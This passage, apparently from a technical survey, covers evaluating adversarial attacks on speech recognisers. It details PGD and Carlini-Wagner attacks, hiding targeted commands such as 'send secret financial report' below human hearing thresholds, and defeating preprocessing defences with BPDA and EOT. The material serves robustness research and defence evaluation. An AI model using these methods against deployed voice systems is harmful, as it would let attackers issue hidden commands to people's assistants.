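Other scores come from neural networks trained to predict a mean opinion score, the average rating listeners would give on a scale from 1 to 5. These networks don't need the original recording for comparison, but they are vulnerable to the same attacks as recognisers. Lin, Tseng and Tsao (2022), in *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples*, attacked one such network, DNSMOS. In their example, a perturbation at −36 dB on the peak-based scale lowered the overall rating DNSMOS gave a clip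 from 3.73 to 1.0. Most of their 35 listeners heard no difference between such clips and the originals.

The opposite error, where audio sounds bad but gets a good predicted score, matters more for a budget. *Attacking UTMOS* (Huang and Toda, 2026) looked for such audio by optimising the waveform directly. The optimiser first covered the speech in white noise, which lowered the score, and then adjusted the noise slightly until the score recovered, while PESQ stayed low. Similarly, when Schwarzer and colleagues tried to use predicted scores as the goal of their attack, it learned to fool the scoring network instead of making the speech unintelligible. An attacker limited only by a predicted score could therefore add as much noise as they like.

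### Questions for listeners

A listening test can measure whether people notice the perturbation, whether they still understand the speaker, and whether they hear the attacker's words. A "yes" on one of these is weak evidence about the others.

The way listeners are questioned also affects the result. When Qin and colleagues played one clip at a time and asked about background noise, listeners reported it only slightly more often in masked examples than in clean speech. When listeners heard both versions and had to pick the more natural one, they chose the original 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Asked whether two clips were identical, they said yes for 76% of pairs with a masked example and 85% of pairs that really were identical. The single-clip question is closest to a real attack, since victims don't have the original to compare. The paired questions are a stricter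 test and suit a claim that nobody can hear the perturbation.

People often hear differences that aren't there, as that 85% shows, so a test needs clean clips. These must be played in the same session as the altered ones, because the other clips affect how often listeners report noise that isn't there. In one of Qin and colleagues' experiments, listeners reported noise in 19% of clean clips, but in only 6% when the other clips were obviously noisy.

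The statistics for a listening test have to account for how many of the pairs differ. Lin and colleagues gave each participant 30 pairs, of which 21 differed, and tested whether anyone did better than the 15 correct answers expected from guessing. But a person who heard no differences and always answered "identical" would get only nine right. The votes on each pair are better evidence of whether people could hear the changes. No pair got more than 10 "different" votes from the 35 participants, and one of the two pairs that got 10 consisted of identical clips.

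*A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) measures separately whether listeners notice an attack and whether they understand it. The attack adds quiet speech to videos to mislead a model that answers questions about them. At a volume setting of 0.25, listeners noticed the extra voice in 69.6% of ratings but understood all its words in 4.3%. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), which hid commands in music, 25 participants per clip first said whether they heard anything abnormal. After learning that the clip contained a voice, they said whether they heard any words, and then chose the phrase from a list. For five of the six clips, only one or two people chose correctly.

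The simplest way to check that the speaker's own words remain intelligible is to have listeners write down what they hear. Participants in the 2023 study could still transcribe the speech correctly for every type of attack, including those they nearly always called noisy.

### Random noise as a control

A perturbation can raise the WER simply because it is noise. Researchers can add random noise under the same limit to find out how much of the damage comes from the attack's design. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) makes this comparison for single perturbations that work on many recordings. With a limit of 100 on the integer scale, it reports a 65% success rate for its perturbation and a far lower one for random noise.

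Prescott and colleagues ran the control at five limits. Their main subject is whether neural audio codecs, networks that compress and rebuild sound, can remove perturbations, including when the attacker plans for the codec. Before adding any codec, they tested the base versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 on 1,000 clips from LibriSpeech, all scaled to a peak of 1. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step that raises the recogniser's loss and then returns to within the budget. These are the WERs in per cent:

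| Cap on each sample | Whisper, noise | Whisper, PGD | wav2vec 2.0, noise | wav2vec 2.0, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 5.25 | 5.25 | 3.94 | 3.94 |
| 0.0001 | 5.28 | 6.75 | 3.89 | 5.77 |
| 0.001 | 5.21 | 38.46 | 3.89 | 10.06 |
| 0.005 | 5.51 | 76.78 | 4.02 | 17.38 |
| 0.01 | 5.60 | 82.09 | 4.43 | 23.23 |
| 0.02 | 6.14 | 95.52 | 5.23 | 34.12 |

With perturbations of size 0.005, random noise barely affects Whisper, while PGD makes it get about three quarters of the words wrong. Audio quality is similar in both cases (PESQ is 2.97 for the noise and 2.85 for the attack), so the extra errors come from the pattern of the perturbation.

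The comparison slightly favours PGD, because the noise is uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Its power is therefore $\varepsilon^2/3$, which is 4.8 dB less than that of a perturbation whose samples are all $\pm\varepsilon$. This difference can't explain the gap, because noise with a cap of 0.01 has more power than any perturbation with a cap of 0.005 and still gives a WER of only 5.60%. A more exact control would set each sample at random to $-\varepsilon$ or $\varepsilon$, or scale the noise to the power of the actual perturbation.

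Every evaluation needs a control that uses random noise as strong as the attack, on both the defended and the undefended recogniser. If a defended system has a WER of 30% under attack and 28% under noise, most of its errors come from poor handling of noise, and the attack has added very little. Either the defence works or the attack is failing to find the changes that cause the most errors, and we can't tell which from the noise result alone. If the attack also causes barely more errors than noise on the undefended system, the attack is probably at fault.

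Testing several budgets helps with that diagnosis. Any perturbation allowed under a small cap is also allowed under a larger one, so the highest achievable WER cannot fall as the cap grows. If the measured WER falls, or levels off well short of total failure, the attack's optimisation is probably getting stuck. Testing only one budget can also give the wrong impression of a model. At 0.0001, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 look about equally robust, but at 0.001 Whisper's WER is almost four times as high.

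Even at the largest cap in the table, wav2vec 2.0 has a WER of 34%. Nafez and colleagues raised the WER of a larger, multilingual wav2vec 2.0 model above 100% in all three of their languages with an SNR limit of 27 dB, roughly comparable to a cap of 0.005. The models, languages and attacks differ, so the smaller model may really be more robust on clear English audiobooks. The attack on it, 100 steps of PGD, may also have been too weak. Testing larger caps would help to distinguish these explanations, since any recogniser should fail once the cap is large enough.

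Testing at several budgets also shows how a defence performs at levels it wasn't trained on. Nafez and colleagues trained their defence on perturbations at 22 dB, louder than in the main test, and then varied the test limit from 17 to 37 dB. For the example recording with an RMS level of 0.1, these limits correspond to caps from 0.014 down to 0.0014.

### Dompteur and audible attacks

Most defences aim for a low WER when the attacker's changes to the audio stay within a fixed limit. Eisenhofer and colleagues set no such limit and instead tried to make any successful attack easy to hear. Their system, Dompteur, is a modified version of Kaldi, an open-source recogniser that combines a neural network with an older statistical method for finding the most likely words.

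Dompteur deletes sounds that people can't hear before the network processes them. It splits the audio into short frames and frequencies and compares the strength $S(n,k)$ of each component with a masking threshold $H(n,k)$. It sets the component to zero if

$$S(n,k) \le H(n,k) + \Phi$$

and keeps it otherwise. The margin $\Phi$, in decibels, makes the filter more aggressive, so that at high settings it also removes quiet sounds that people could hear. A second filter discards everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz. Eisenhofer and colleagues then trained the recogniser from scratch on filtered speech. Ordinary Kaldi had evidently been using inaudible detail, since its WER rose from 5.90% to 8.74% when they gave it filtered audio.

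Their attacker knew all of this and had every parameter. It tried to make Dompteur transcribe 50 clips of about five seconds each as "send secret financial report". The attack computed gradients through both filters, ran for up to 2,000 steps at each of four step sizes, and kept the least noisy successful result for each clip. They also tried an existing attack that hides its perturbation below the masking threshold but doesn't account for the filters. It never succeeded, so testing with that attack alone would have made Dompteur look unbreakable.

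| System and attack | Successes out of 50 | Mean segmental SNR of successes (dB) | Clean WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, no masking | 50 | 5.8 | 5.90 |
| Kaldi, with masking | 37 | 8.7 | 5.90 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.4 | 6.10 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 | −4.7 | 6.45 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 | −7.1 | 6.68 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 | −15.6 | 7.37 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 | none | 7.83 |

The paper's headline result is that Dompteur forces the attacker to add 24.33 dB of noise on average. That is the difference between 8.71 dB for the masked attack on Kaldi and −15.62 dB at $\Phi = 12$, but the second figure is the mean of only two successful attacks. The result at $\Phi = 6$ is smaller but much better supported, because the attack worked on 46 clips. Their mean segmental SNR was 13.4 dB lower than that of the masked attack on Kaldi, and the perturbation was stronger than the speech.

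The failures at higher margins are harder to interpret. When the filter deletes a component, it also sets the attacker's gradient for that component to zero, so the gradient gives no indication that making the component louder would bring it back above the threshold. A method that searched for such changes might succeed more often, and Eisenhofer and colleagues call for new attack strategies.

The defence was also less effective for some sounds than for others. With the command hidden in music, the attack on Dompteur at $\Phi = 0$ worked for all 50 clips at a mean of 26.35 dB, slightly quieter than the unmasked attack on ordinary Kaldi. At $\Phi = 12$ it worked for three clips, at 1.94 dB.

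To test whether people notice the noise, Eisenhofer and colleagues had 355 participants rate the sound quality of speech, music and birdsong from 0 to 100. Each set contained attacks on Kaldi and Dompteur, an unaltered original and a deliberately bad version. The ratings differed strongly between versions, and they conclude that attacks on Dompteur are clearly audible. They used the least noisy successful attacks at $\Phi = 12$, which makes the result more convincing, though for speech there were very few to choose from. But the participants compared versions side by side and knew they were judging quality, so the test doesn't show how many people would become suspicious on hearing a single noisy clip at home.

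### When nobody is listening

Making an attack audible helps only if someone hears it and can act in time. If a home assistant is in an empty house, an attacker with access to a loudspeaker doesn't need a hidden command and can play a recording of someone saying "unlock the front door". Eisenhofer and colleagues acknowledge that no defence of this kind can stop that without also blocking legitimate users. The only remaining benefit in that situation is that hidden attacks succeed less often, and at $\Phi = 6$ four in 50 failed.

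Transcription services have the same problem on a larger scale, because software processes most uploads without anyone listening first. A separate program could flag recordings with unusually loud noise, but it would need its own test that includes counting false alarms on ordinary noisy recordings.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker may not need to hide the noise, even from people who listen to the audio. Someone who wants a hateful video to get past a transcript filter needs viewers to understand the speech, which they can do despite a background hiss. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested only targeted attacks, so their results don't show how well Dompteur would transcribe such a video. A suitable budget for testing this would allow audible noise but limit the loss of intelligibility, measured by asking people to transcribe the audio.

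*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) takes this approach in an attack on the component that turns speech into discrete symbols for a language model. The attack is meant to keep recordings usable, with noise comparable to that of a café or street, and listeners rated their quality 3.01 on average. The paper argues that hearing the noise doesn't help a defender much, because the filters it tested couldn't remove the noise and some recordings, such as those used in legal proceedings, can't be replaced. A court could still have a person transcribe the recording, but only if someone listened to it before relying on the automatic transcript.

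## Gradient attacks with full knowledge of the recogniser

Even within a perturbation budget, an attacker can choose from an enormous number of altered recordings, because a five-second clip at 16 kHz has 80,000 samples and the attacker may change every one. An attacker with the recogniser's parameters can use gradients to search for changes that cause many errors. If the search misses these changes, the WER stays low and the recogniser looks robust, so evaluators need to check the attack as carefully as the defence.

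### Projected gradient descent

PGD is the usual white-box attack on recognisers, and researchers also compare other methods against it. *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) presents an attack that needs only Whisper's transcripts, and it includes PGD to show how much an attacker gains from access to the parameters.

The untargeted version looks for the perturbation that makes the correct transcript $y$ as unlikely as possible:

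$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y).$$

It starts from the unaltered recording, $\delta_0 = 0$, or from random noise within the cap. At each step it runs the recogniser forwards to get the loss $L$, then backwards to get the derivative of the loss with respect to every sample. It then applies the update

$$\delta_{j+1} = \text{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta_j + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(x+\delta_j, y))\big).$$

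The sign function keeps only the direction of each derivative, so every sample moves by the same amount, $\alpha$. This suits a cap on each sample's change because, for small changes, the loss rises by roughly the sum of each sample's change times its derivative. That sum is largest when every sample moves as far as the cap allows in the direction of its derivative, even if the derivative is tiny. The clip is the projection, which brings any sample that has gone past the cap back to it.

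The recording from the last section has an RMS level of 0.1, so a 27 dB limit gives a cap of 0.0045. If $\alpha$ is a quarter of the cap, the perturbation at a sample whose derivative stays positive reaches the cap after four steps, and the clip holds it there on the fifth. If the derivative then turns negative, the perturbation at that sample moves back by about 0.0011. With an L2 limit instead of a cap, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation by a single factor.

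The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of steps. Żelasko and colleagues used seven, Nafez and colleagues 50, and Olivier and Raj 100. Taking one step of size $\varepsilon$ gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes much less computation and is normally weaker.

Nafez and colleagues add two refinements. The first is momentum, which replaces the current gradient $g_j$ with a running total:

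$$m_{j+1} = \mu\, m_j + \frac{g_j}{\|g_j\|_1}.$$

The attack uses the sign of $m_{j+1}$, so a sample does not reverse direction every time its derivative changes sign. It also halves the step size $\alpha$ whenever the loss has failed to improve for ten steps in a row. With a fixed step of $\varepsilon/4$ and a start at zero, each sample can take only nine values from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. Halving the step lets the attack make finer adjustments once the large steps have stopped helping.

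### Loss and word error rate

PGD works the same way on both kinds of recogniser. The loss $L$ is the model's training loss from the first section, computed on the altered recording. This is either the CTC loss or, for a model such as Whisper, the cross-entropy, which scores each token given the correct tokens before it.

In image classification, a high enough loss guarantees a misclassification. With ten classes, once the correct class has a probability below 10%, some other class must have a higher probability. A transcript, however, contains many words, and a huge loss may come from just one of them.

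A perturbation that produces a higher loss can cause fewer word errors. Suppose a sentence has ten words of one token each, and the decoder receives the correct earlier words at each step. One perturbation lowers the probability of the first word to one in a million and leaves the other nine at 0.99, which gives a loss of 13.9 and one error. Another lowers the probability of every correct word to 0.4 while some wrong word has 0.5, which gives a loss of 9.2 and ten errors.

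In use, the decoder continues from its own output rather than from the correct earlier words, so a wrong first word may spoil the rest of the sentence or do no further harm. The loss doesn't measure this effect, because every term is computed with the correct earlier words. It also has no terms for words beyond the end of the correct transcript, so PGD doesn't directly optimise for the loops that push Whisper's WER above 100%.

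CTC models don't feed their output back in, but their loss can still mislead. The toy model from the first section had two frames and two symbols, A and the blank, and the correct transcript was "A". This table shows two ways of attacking it:

| | Probability of A, frame 1 | Probability of A, frame 2 | Loss | Greedy transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.22 | A |
| Attack on both frames | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.54 | (empty) |
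| Attack mainly on frame 2 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.56 | A |

The attack that mainly changes frame 2 has the higher loss, but the transcript is still correct. The attack on both frames only works against greedy decoding. It leaves "A" with a total probability of 0.58 and the empty transcript with 0.42, so a beam search that adds up the probabilities of each transcript's alignments would still output "A". The same recording therefore has a WER of 100% with greedy decoding and 0% with this beam search.

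Attackers can't avoid this problem by following the gradient of the WER itself, because that gradient is zero almost everywhere. Decoding picks one text from many, so a small change to the audio either leaves the transcript unchanged or changes it abruptly. If a separate language model also influences that choice, an attack whose loss ignores it may produce errors that the language model then corrects. Olivier and Raj decoded without an external language model, as did Żelasko and colleagues for DeepSpeech 2, so their results may not carry over to systems that use one.

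Evaluators can reduce the mismatch by transcribing the audio every few steps with the real system's decoder settings and keeping the perturbation with the highest WER. This is realistic because an attacker who has the parameters can also run the decoder.

### The Carlini-Wagner objective

PGD measures how much damage fits within a fixed budget. The targeted attack by Carlini and Wagner instead looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen sentence $t$:

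$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x+\delta, t) \quad \text{subject to } \text{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau.$$

Here $\ell$ is the CTC loss for the target sentence, and $c$ sets how much reaching the target matters compared with keeping the perturbation quiet. The limit $\tau$ starts high, and the attack lowers it each time the optimiser finds a perturbation that works, until it can find no quieter one. Carlini and Wagner allowed up to 5,000 steps for speech, but getting classical music to be transcribed as a sentence took 20,000, so a step count that is enough for one task may be too low for another.

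The CTC loss wastes some of the perturbation. If the model already outputs "ABCX" and the target is "ABCD", only the last letter needs to change, but the loss also rewards making the A more certain. Carlini and Wagner therefore added another stage. They took the string of frame symbols $\pi$ from a successful example and penalised only the frames where some other symbol still beat the desired one:

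$$\ell_i = \max\Big(\max_{s \ne \pi_i} f(x+\delta)^i_s - f(x+\delta)^i_{\pi_i},\; 0\Big).$$

Here $f(x+\delta)^i_s$ is the probability of symbol $s$ at frame $i$. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, but its explanation matches the order used here.) Each frame also has its own weight $c_i$, because some characters are harder to produce than others. The average perturbation fell from −31 to −38 dB, which is less than half the original amplitude. However, the new loss guarantees the target only under greedy decoding, so beam search often gave a slightly different sentence.

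*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) added a model of human hearing, like the one in MP3 encoding, to a gradient attack on an older type of recogniser. Qin and colleagues did something similar for an encoder-decoder, with cross-entropy in place of the CTC loss. Their attack first runs targeted PGD with a shrinking cap, stepping against the gradient to lower the target's loss, and then applies the masking penalty described in the last section. The first stage is needed because a large perturbation is very hard to push below the masking threshold while it still fools the network. In Olivier and Raj's tests, the masked version reached the target about as often as the Carlini-Wagner attack, with SNRs that differed by at most 3 dB.

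Nafez and colleagues adapted the objective for untargeted tests by minimising $\|\delta\|_2^2 - c \cdot L(x+\delta, y)$. Their version runs for 1,000 steps, tries five values of $c$, and keeps the perturbation with the highest WER.

### Why AutoAttack only half fits

Researchers who test image classifiers often use AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks. It needs almost no tuning, so a tester can't accidentally weaken it with bad settings. Nafez and colleagues found that only two of the four attacks make sense for speech.

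One of the unsuitable attacks is a targeted version of PGD whose loss, the difference of logits ratio, depends on how the classifier ranks all the classes by score. The other, FAB, searches for the nearest point on the boundary between two classes. A recogniser scores characters or tokens at each step (Whisper has more than 50,000 tokens), but it does not rank whole transcripts. The number of possible transcripts also grows exponentially with length. One could define a boundary around all the recordings that the model transcribes perfectly, but the transcript of a recording just outside it might have only one wrong word.

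Nafez and colleagues kept two attacks. The first is PGD with an adaptive step size, applied to the CTC or cross-entropy loss. When the loss stagnates, it halves the step and restarts from the best perturbation so far. The second, Square Attack, uses no gradients. On images, it changes random squares of pixels and keeps the changes that help. For speech, it changes patches of a spectrogram, which shows the sound's frequencies over time, then converts the spectrogram back into a waveform and clips it to the budget. Its objective is WER, so unlike PGD it takes the decoder into account. For each recording, Nafez and colleagues report the worse of the two results.

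"AutoAttack" in a speech paper can therefore mean a suite with only one gradient attack, whose strength is less well established than the original's. Nafez and colleagues ran it on a public model and transferred the adversarial examples to their defended systems, where it gave a lower WER than plain PGD with 1,000 steps in five of six comparisons. Transferred examples are an imperfect test of white-box strength, but the result gives no reason to treat the adapted suite as the strongest available attack.

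### Stopping too soon

Armory is an open-source platform for testing AI models under attack. Its *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* reports results for the masked targeted attack on Deep Speech 2 with three step limits, each tested on 320 recordings. The WER was 63% with 100 steps, 20% with 200 and 11% with 400.

These figures almost certainly compare the transcripts with the attacker's target sentence, so a lower WER means a stronger attack. Armory doesn't state this directly, but it marks some other targeted results as scored against the true transcript and leaves these unmarked. If these were scored against the true transcript, longer attacks would do less damage, and the 400-step attack would barely differ from no attack, since the clean WER is 10%. Qin and colleagues, who designed the attack, also score it against the target.

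With 400 steps, the attack gets nearly all of the attacker's words into Deep Speech 2's transcript, but an evaluator who stopped at 100 would conclude that the model resists most of them. The WER was still falling between 200 and 400 steps, so the attack may not have finished by 400. These step limits appear to apply to the first stage of the attack, which is available ready-made for DeepSpeech in the ART software library.

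Step counts from different papers aren't directly comparable, because step size and starting budget matter too. Żelasko and colleagues reached a target WER of 5.1% on DeepSpeech 2 with only 100 first-stage steps. For Espresso, they raised the starting budget from 0.01 to 0.75 to get a similar result.

Armory also ran attacks with and without a defence, which Armory's *Scenarios* identifies as MP3 compression. Here all the WERs, in per cent, are against the true transcript:

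| Attack | SNR limit (dB) | Undefended | With MP3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenansville | 20 | 27 | 36 |
| Kenansville | 30 | 11 | 17 |
| Untargeted PGD | 20 | 46 | 53 |
| Untargeted PGD | 30 | 46 | 50 |
| Untargeted PGD | 40 | 33 | 36 |
| Targeted PGD | 20 | 103 | 101 |
| Targeted PGD | 30 | 102 | 99 |
| Targeted PGD | 40 | 88 | 84 |

The Kenansville attack deletes the weakest frequency components of the recording. People hardly notice the loss, but recognisers sometimes rely on those components. The attack uses neither gradients nor the recogniser's output.

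The defended system does worse in every untargeted row, partly because MP3 compression raises the clean WER from 10% to 13%. That increase can't explain the nine-point gap under the 20 dB Kenansville attack, which Armory ran on 1,000 recordings. Perhaps the compression discards some of the detail that the attack left. Each PGD result comes from only 100 recordings, so gaps of three or four points may be due to chance.

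Compression did more against a different targeted attack, which changed a few words in the target transcript, such as "good" to "bad", to reverse the sentence's meaning. Armory measured the share of transcripts that contradicted the original. Compression reduced this share only from 98% to 96% at 20 dB, but from 53% to 34% at 40 dB.

The table also suggests that the untargeted attack was weak. At 20 dB, targeted PGD made Deep Speech 2 get essentially every word wrong, while untargeted PGD, which only had to cause errors of any kind, reached an error rate of 46%. The untargeted attack could have used any perturbation available to the targeted one, so 46% greatly understates what an attacker could do. Armory gives no step counts for these rows, and unequal settings may have contributed to the gap. The untargeted attack may also be weaker because it has no target text, so it can raise the loss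 without making any wrong word the most likely one.

### Rankings that depend on the attack

Olivier and Raj ran the same attacks on seven English recognisers, with the same settings for each, to see which designs were easiest to attack. Some of their models used LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes a sequence in order. Others used Transformers, which can relate any part of a sequence to any other. These are the results of the Carlini-Wagner attack on 100 recordings for five of the models:

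| Model | Exact target sentences (%) | SNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 66 | 14 |
| LSTM with CTC | 91 | 23 |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 100 | 37 |
| Transformer with CTC | 100 | 40 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 100 | 32 |

Transformers were much easier than LSTMs to attack with the Carlini-Wagner method, which always reached its target on them and needed a far quieter perturbation. Under untargeted PGD, however, Transformers had lower WERs than LSTMs. An evaluator who ran only one of these attacks would therefore base their recommendation of the more robust model on which attack they happened to choose.

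The attacks' different goals don't fully resolve the contradiction. A recording that produces an unrelated target sentence at 37 dB also prevents the correct transcription. If an untargeted attack leaves most of the words intact at that level, it has missed perturbations that exist. The Carlini-Wagner results therefore carry more weight for the Transformers. The LSTMs' apparent resistance to that attack could be real or reflect another failed search.

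Encoder-decoders looked harder to attack than CTC models under both methods. Olivier and Raj suggest that this may be because encoder-decoders are deeper. Greater depth can make gradients less useful without making the model more robust, an effect known as gradient masking or obfuscation.

Newer models don't follow that pattern. Nafez and colleagues attacked four undefended public models in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic with 50 steps at 27 dB, and all twelve WERs were above 100%. Because WER exaggerates loops and broken words, the character error rate is a better guide. In Polish it was 83.2% for Whisper-Medium and 78.8% for Whisper large-v3-turbo, but 63.7% for MMS-1B and 54.7% for wav2vec 2.0, the two CTC models. Both Whisper models also had higher rates than the CTC models in Portuguese and Arabic. The tests by Prescott and colleagues on smaller English models, described in the last section,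 suggest the same. These comparisons can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training data or the choice of attack.

### Checking that an attack has converged

Several simple checks can show that an attack has not found the worst permitted perturbation, though no test can prove that it has. The most obvious is to run the attack for longer. If doubling the number of steps raises the WER noticeably, the original figure was too low. Armory's results show how large this effect can be.

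Published white-box results on defended models often lack this check. Nafez and colleagues used the 50-step attack to measure Whisper-Medium's WER in Polish, which was 57.5% with TransferBreaker and 57.0% with ordinary adversarial training. They tried 1,000 steps of plain PGD only on transferred examples, where it raised the Portuguese WER for Whisper-Medium to 25.3%, compared with 21.7% for their own attack. A longer white-box attack might raise the two Polish figures by different amounts, so the half-point difference is weak evidence of which defence is better.

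A plot of the loss at each step shows why an attack stopped improving. If the loss is still climbing at the end, the attack needs more steps. A loss that jumps up and down suggests that the steps are too large, which an adaptive step size can fix. If the loss hardly moves from the start, the gradients may be useless because of masking or a programming error. The plot should show the WER too, since the loss can keep rising after the transcript has stopped changing.

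PGD can get stuck at a point where every small change lowers the loss, even though other perturbations within the budget would raise it much more. Restarting from different random noise may let it find them. The evaluator should keep the highest WER for each recording, because an attacker would choose the best of several attempts. If extra restarts keep raising the average WER across recordings, the search is unreliable and needs more of them. Restarting from the best perturbation so far, as in the adapted AutoAttack, refines a known solution but explores less.

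Testing the larger budgets recommended in the last section can also reveal when an attack's search is failing, because any recogniser should fail under a large enough budget. Armory's untargeted PGD gave 46% at both 30 and 20 dB, even though the 20 dB limit allows more than three times the amplitude, which suggests that the attack was stuck. Żelasko and colleagues raised the cap to 0.2, and PGD pushed every system tested above 100%, with or without a defence. Success at such a large budget is weak evidence, because noise that loud can ruin a transcript even without gradients.

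Finally, no weaker attack should cause more errors than PGD. With the same budget, a gradient-free attack, single-step FGSM and a targeted attack scored against the true transcript all choose from the same permitted perturbations as PGD. If any of them causes more errors, PGD has missed a more damaging perturbation. A better result from the gradient-free attack particularly suggests gradient masking, which affects only attacks that use gradients. A worse result doesn't rule out masking, because gradient-free searches are often weak on long transcripts. The genetic algorithm that Olivier and Raj tried, which evolves perturbations by trial and error, added only about 7 to 20 points to the WER at 20 dB.

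Żelasko and colleagues found a clear failure of this check in their Espresso recogniser. With a cap of 0.01, they attacked both the standard version and the one trained without label smoothing, a technique that teaches a model to be slightly less certain of the correct answer:

| Espresso model | Clean WER (%) | FGSM, one step (%) | PGD, seven steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With label smoothing | 4.4 | 65.3 | 22.6 |
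| Without label smoothing | 4.1 | 22.2 | 58.6 |

The highest WERs for the two models, 65.3% and 58.6%, give no sign that label smoothing helped. Smoothing cut the WER under PGD by more than half, but the single step of FGSM did much more damage to the smoothed model than PGD did. Loudness alone doesn't explain the extra errors, since random noise of about the same power gave a WER of only 11.9%.

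Both attacks aimed at a random target sentence and seldom produced it, so PGD may have progressed slowly towards the target while leaving many of the original words intact. More steps, or a loss based on the correct transcript, might have restored the usual ranking of the two attacks. An evaluator can improve such a test without rerunning anything by taking the highest WER that any of the attacks achieved on each recording.

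## Attacks that go through a preprocessing defence

Preprocessing defences alter the audio before it reaches the recogniser. An attacker with full knowledge can account for this step, but computing gradients through it is often difficult. If the evaluator gets those gradients wrong, even a weak defence can have a low WER under attack.

### Adding the defence after the attack

The easiest test is to attack the bare recogniser and then pass the adversarial examples through the defence. *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition* tests a purifier this way. The purifier adds a little random noise to the recording, then uses a neural network to remove the noise and, ideally, the perturbation with it. The Carlini-Wagner attack made DeepSpeech output the exact target sentence for 94.3% of the long clips without the purifier, and for none of them with the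 purifier at its second-lowest setting.

Almost any disturbance might have had the same effect, because the Carlini-Wagner attack makes the perturbation quieter until it only just works, which leaves no margin for unexpected changes to the audio. The purifier also did not recover the speaker's words. Character accuracy (100% minus the CER) on the attacked long clips was 40.1% after purification, and purification lowered it on clean clips from 86.1% to 64.8%. The purifier is a public model, so an attacker could download it and include it in the attack.

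To include a preprocessing step $C$, the attacker maximises the recogniser's loss on the processed audio:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(C(x+\delta), y).$$

By the chain rule, the gradient for the attack is

$$\nabla_\delta L = J_C(x+\delta)^\top \, \nabla_z L(z, y), \qquad z = C(x+\delta).$$

The Jacobian $J_C$ holds the derivative of every output sample of $C$ with respect to every input sample. If $C$ is an ordinary neural network, the software that trained it can compute this product, and the attacker can run PGD on the whole system as if it were one model.

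### Gradient masking and its remedies

Gradient masking occurs when a defence hides errors from gradient attacks without removing them. The standard reference is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), a paper on image classifiers. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) describes gradient masking as a recurring failure, in which defences looked robust under approximate gradients until attacks with correct gradients broke them.

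Rounding is the simplest example. Suppose a defence rounds every sample to the nearest 0.01, and one sample is 0.0042. The defence outputs 0 for this sample and for any value very close to it, so the derivative is zero and PGD leaves the sample unchanged. But raising the sample by 0.0009, to 0.0051, would change the output to 0.01. The gradient does not reflect this jump, which is more than ten times as large as the change that causes it.

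Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to work around the missing derivative. The attack runs the real defence in the forward pass, but in the backward pass it uses the derivative of a smooth function that behaves similarly. The usual choice is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, so $J_C$ drops out of the formula. In the rounding example, if the recogniser's loss rises with the output, BPDA raises the sample at every step. After four steps of 0.00025, the sample reaches 0.0052 and the output jumps.

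The identity is a good approximation only for a defence that changes the audio in simple ways. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares defences for images. BPDA works well against blurring filters and JPEG compression, which leave the input largely intact. It is much less effective against purifiers based on diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise in many small steps, because these make large, structured changes even to clean images. A defence that fails under BPDA is therefore weak, but one that survives may do so only because the identity approximates it poorly. In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, adaptive attacks made most of 22 transformations ineffective, but BPDA could not break some of the audio compression formats, either because those formats are robust or because the identity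 approximates them poorly.

Some defences are random and process the same recording differently each time. The attacker can then average the gradient over several runs, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT):

$$\nabla_\delta L \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_\delta L(C_{r_k}(x+\delta), y),$$

where $r_k$ stands for the random numbers in run $k$. Suppose the derivative for one sample is 1 on average, but varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3. If the variation follows a normal distribution, a single run gives the wrong sign 37% of the time, and the average of 20 runs does so only 7% of the time. Each step then costs 20 times as much.

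### Neural codecs and the quantisation step

The codec study by Prescott and colleagues compares three attacks on the same defended systems. A neural audio codec turns sound into a sequence of vectors, replaces each vector with entries from fixed lists, and rebuilds the waveform from those entries. The lists are called codebooks. In residual vector quantisation (RVQ), the first codebook supplies the entry closest to the vector, the next supplies the entry closest to the remainder, and so on:

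$$q_k = \arg\min_{e \in \mathcal{C}_k} \|r_k - e\|_2, \qquad r_{k+1} = r_k - q_k.$$

A codec might encode the one-dimensional value 0.83 with two codebooks, the first containing 0 and 1 and the second containing −0.2, 0 and 0.2. It picks 1 from the first, which leaves a remainder of −0.17, and then −0.2 from the second, so the rebuilt value is 0.8. Using more codebooks preserves more details of the speech, but also more of the perturbation.

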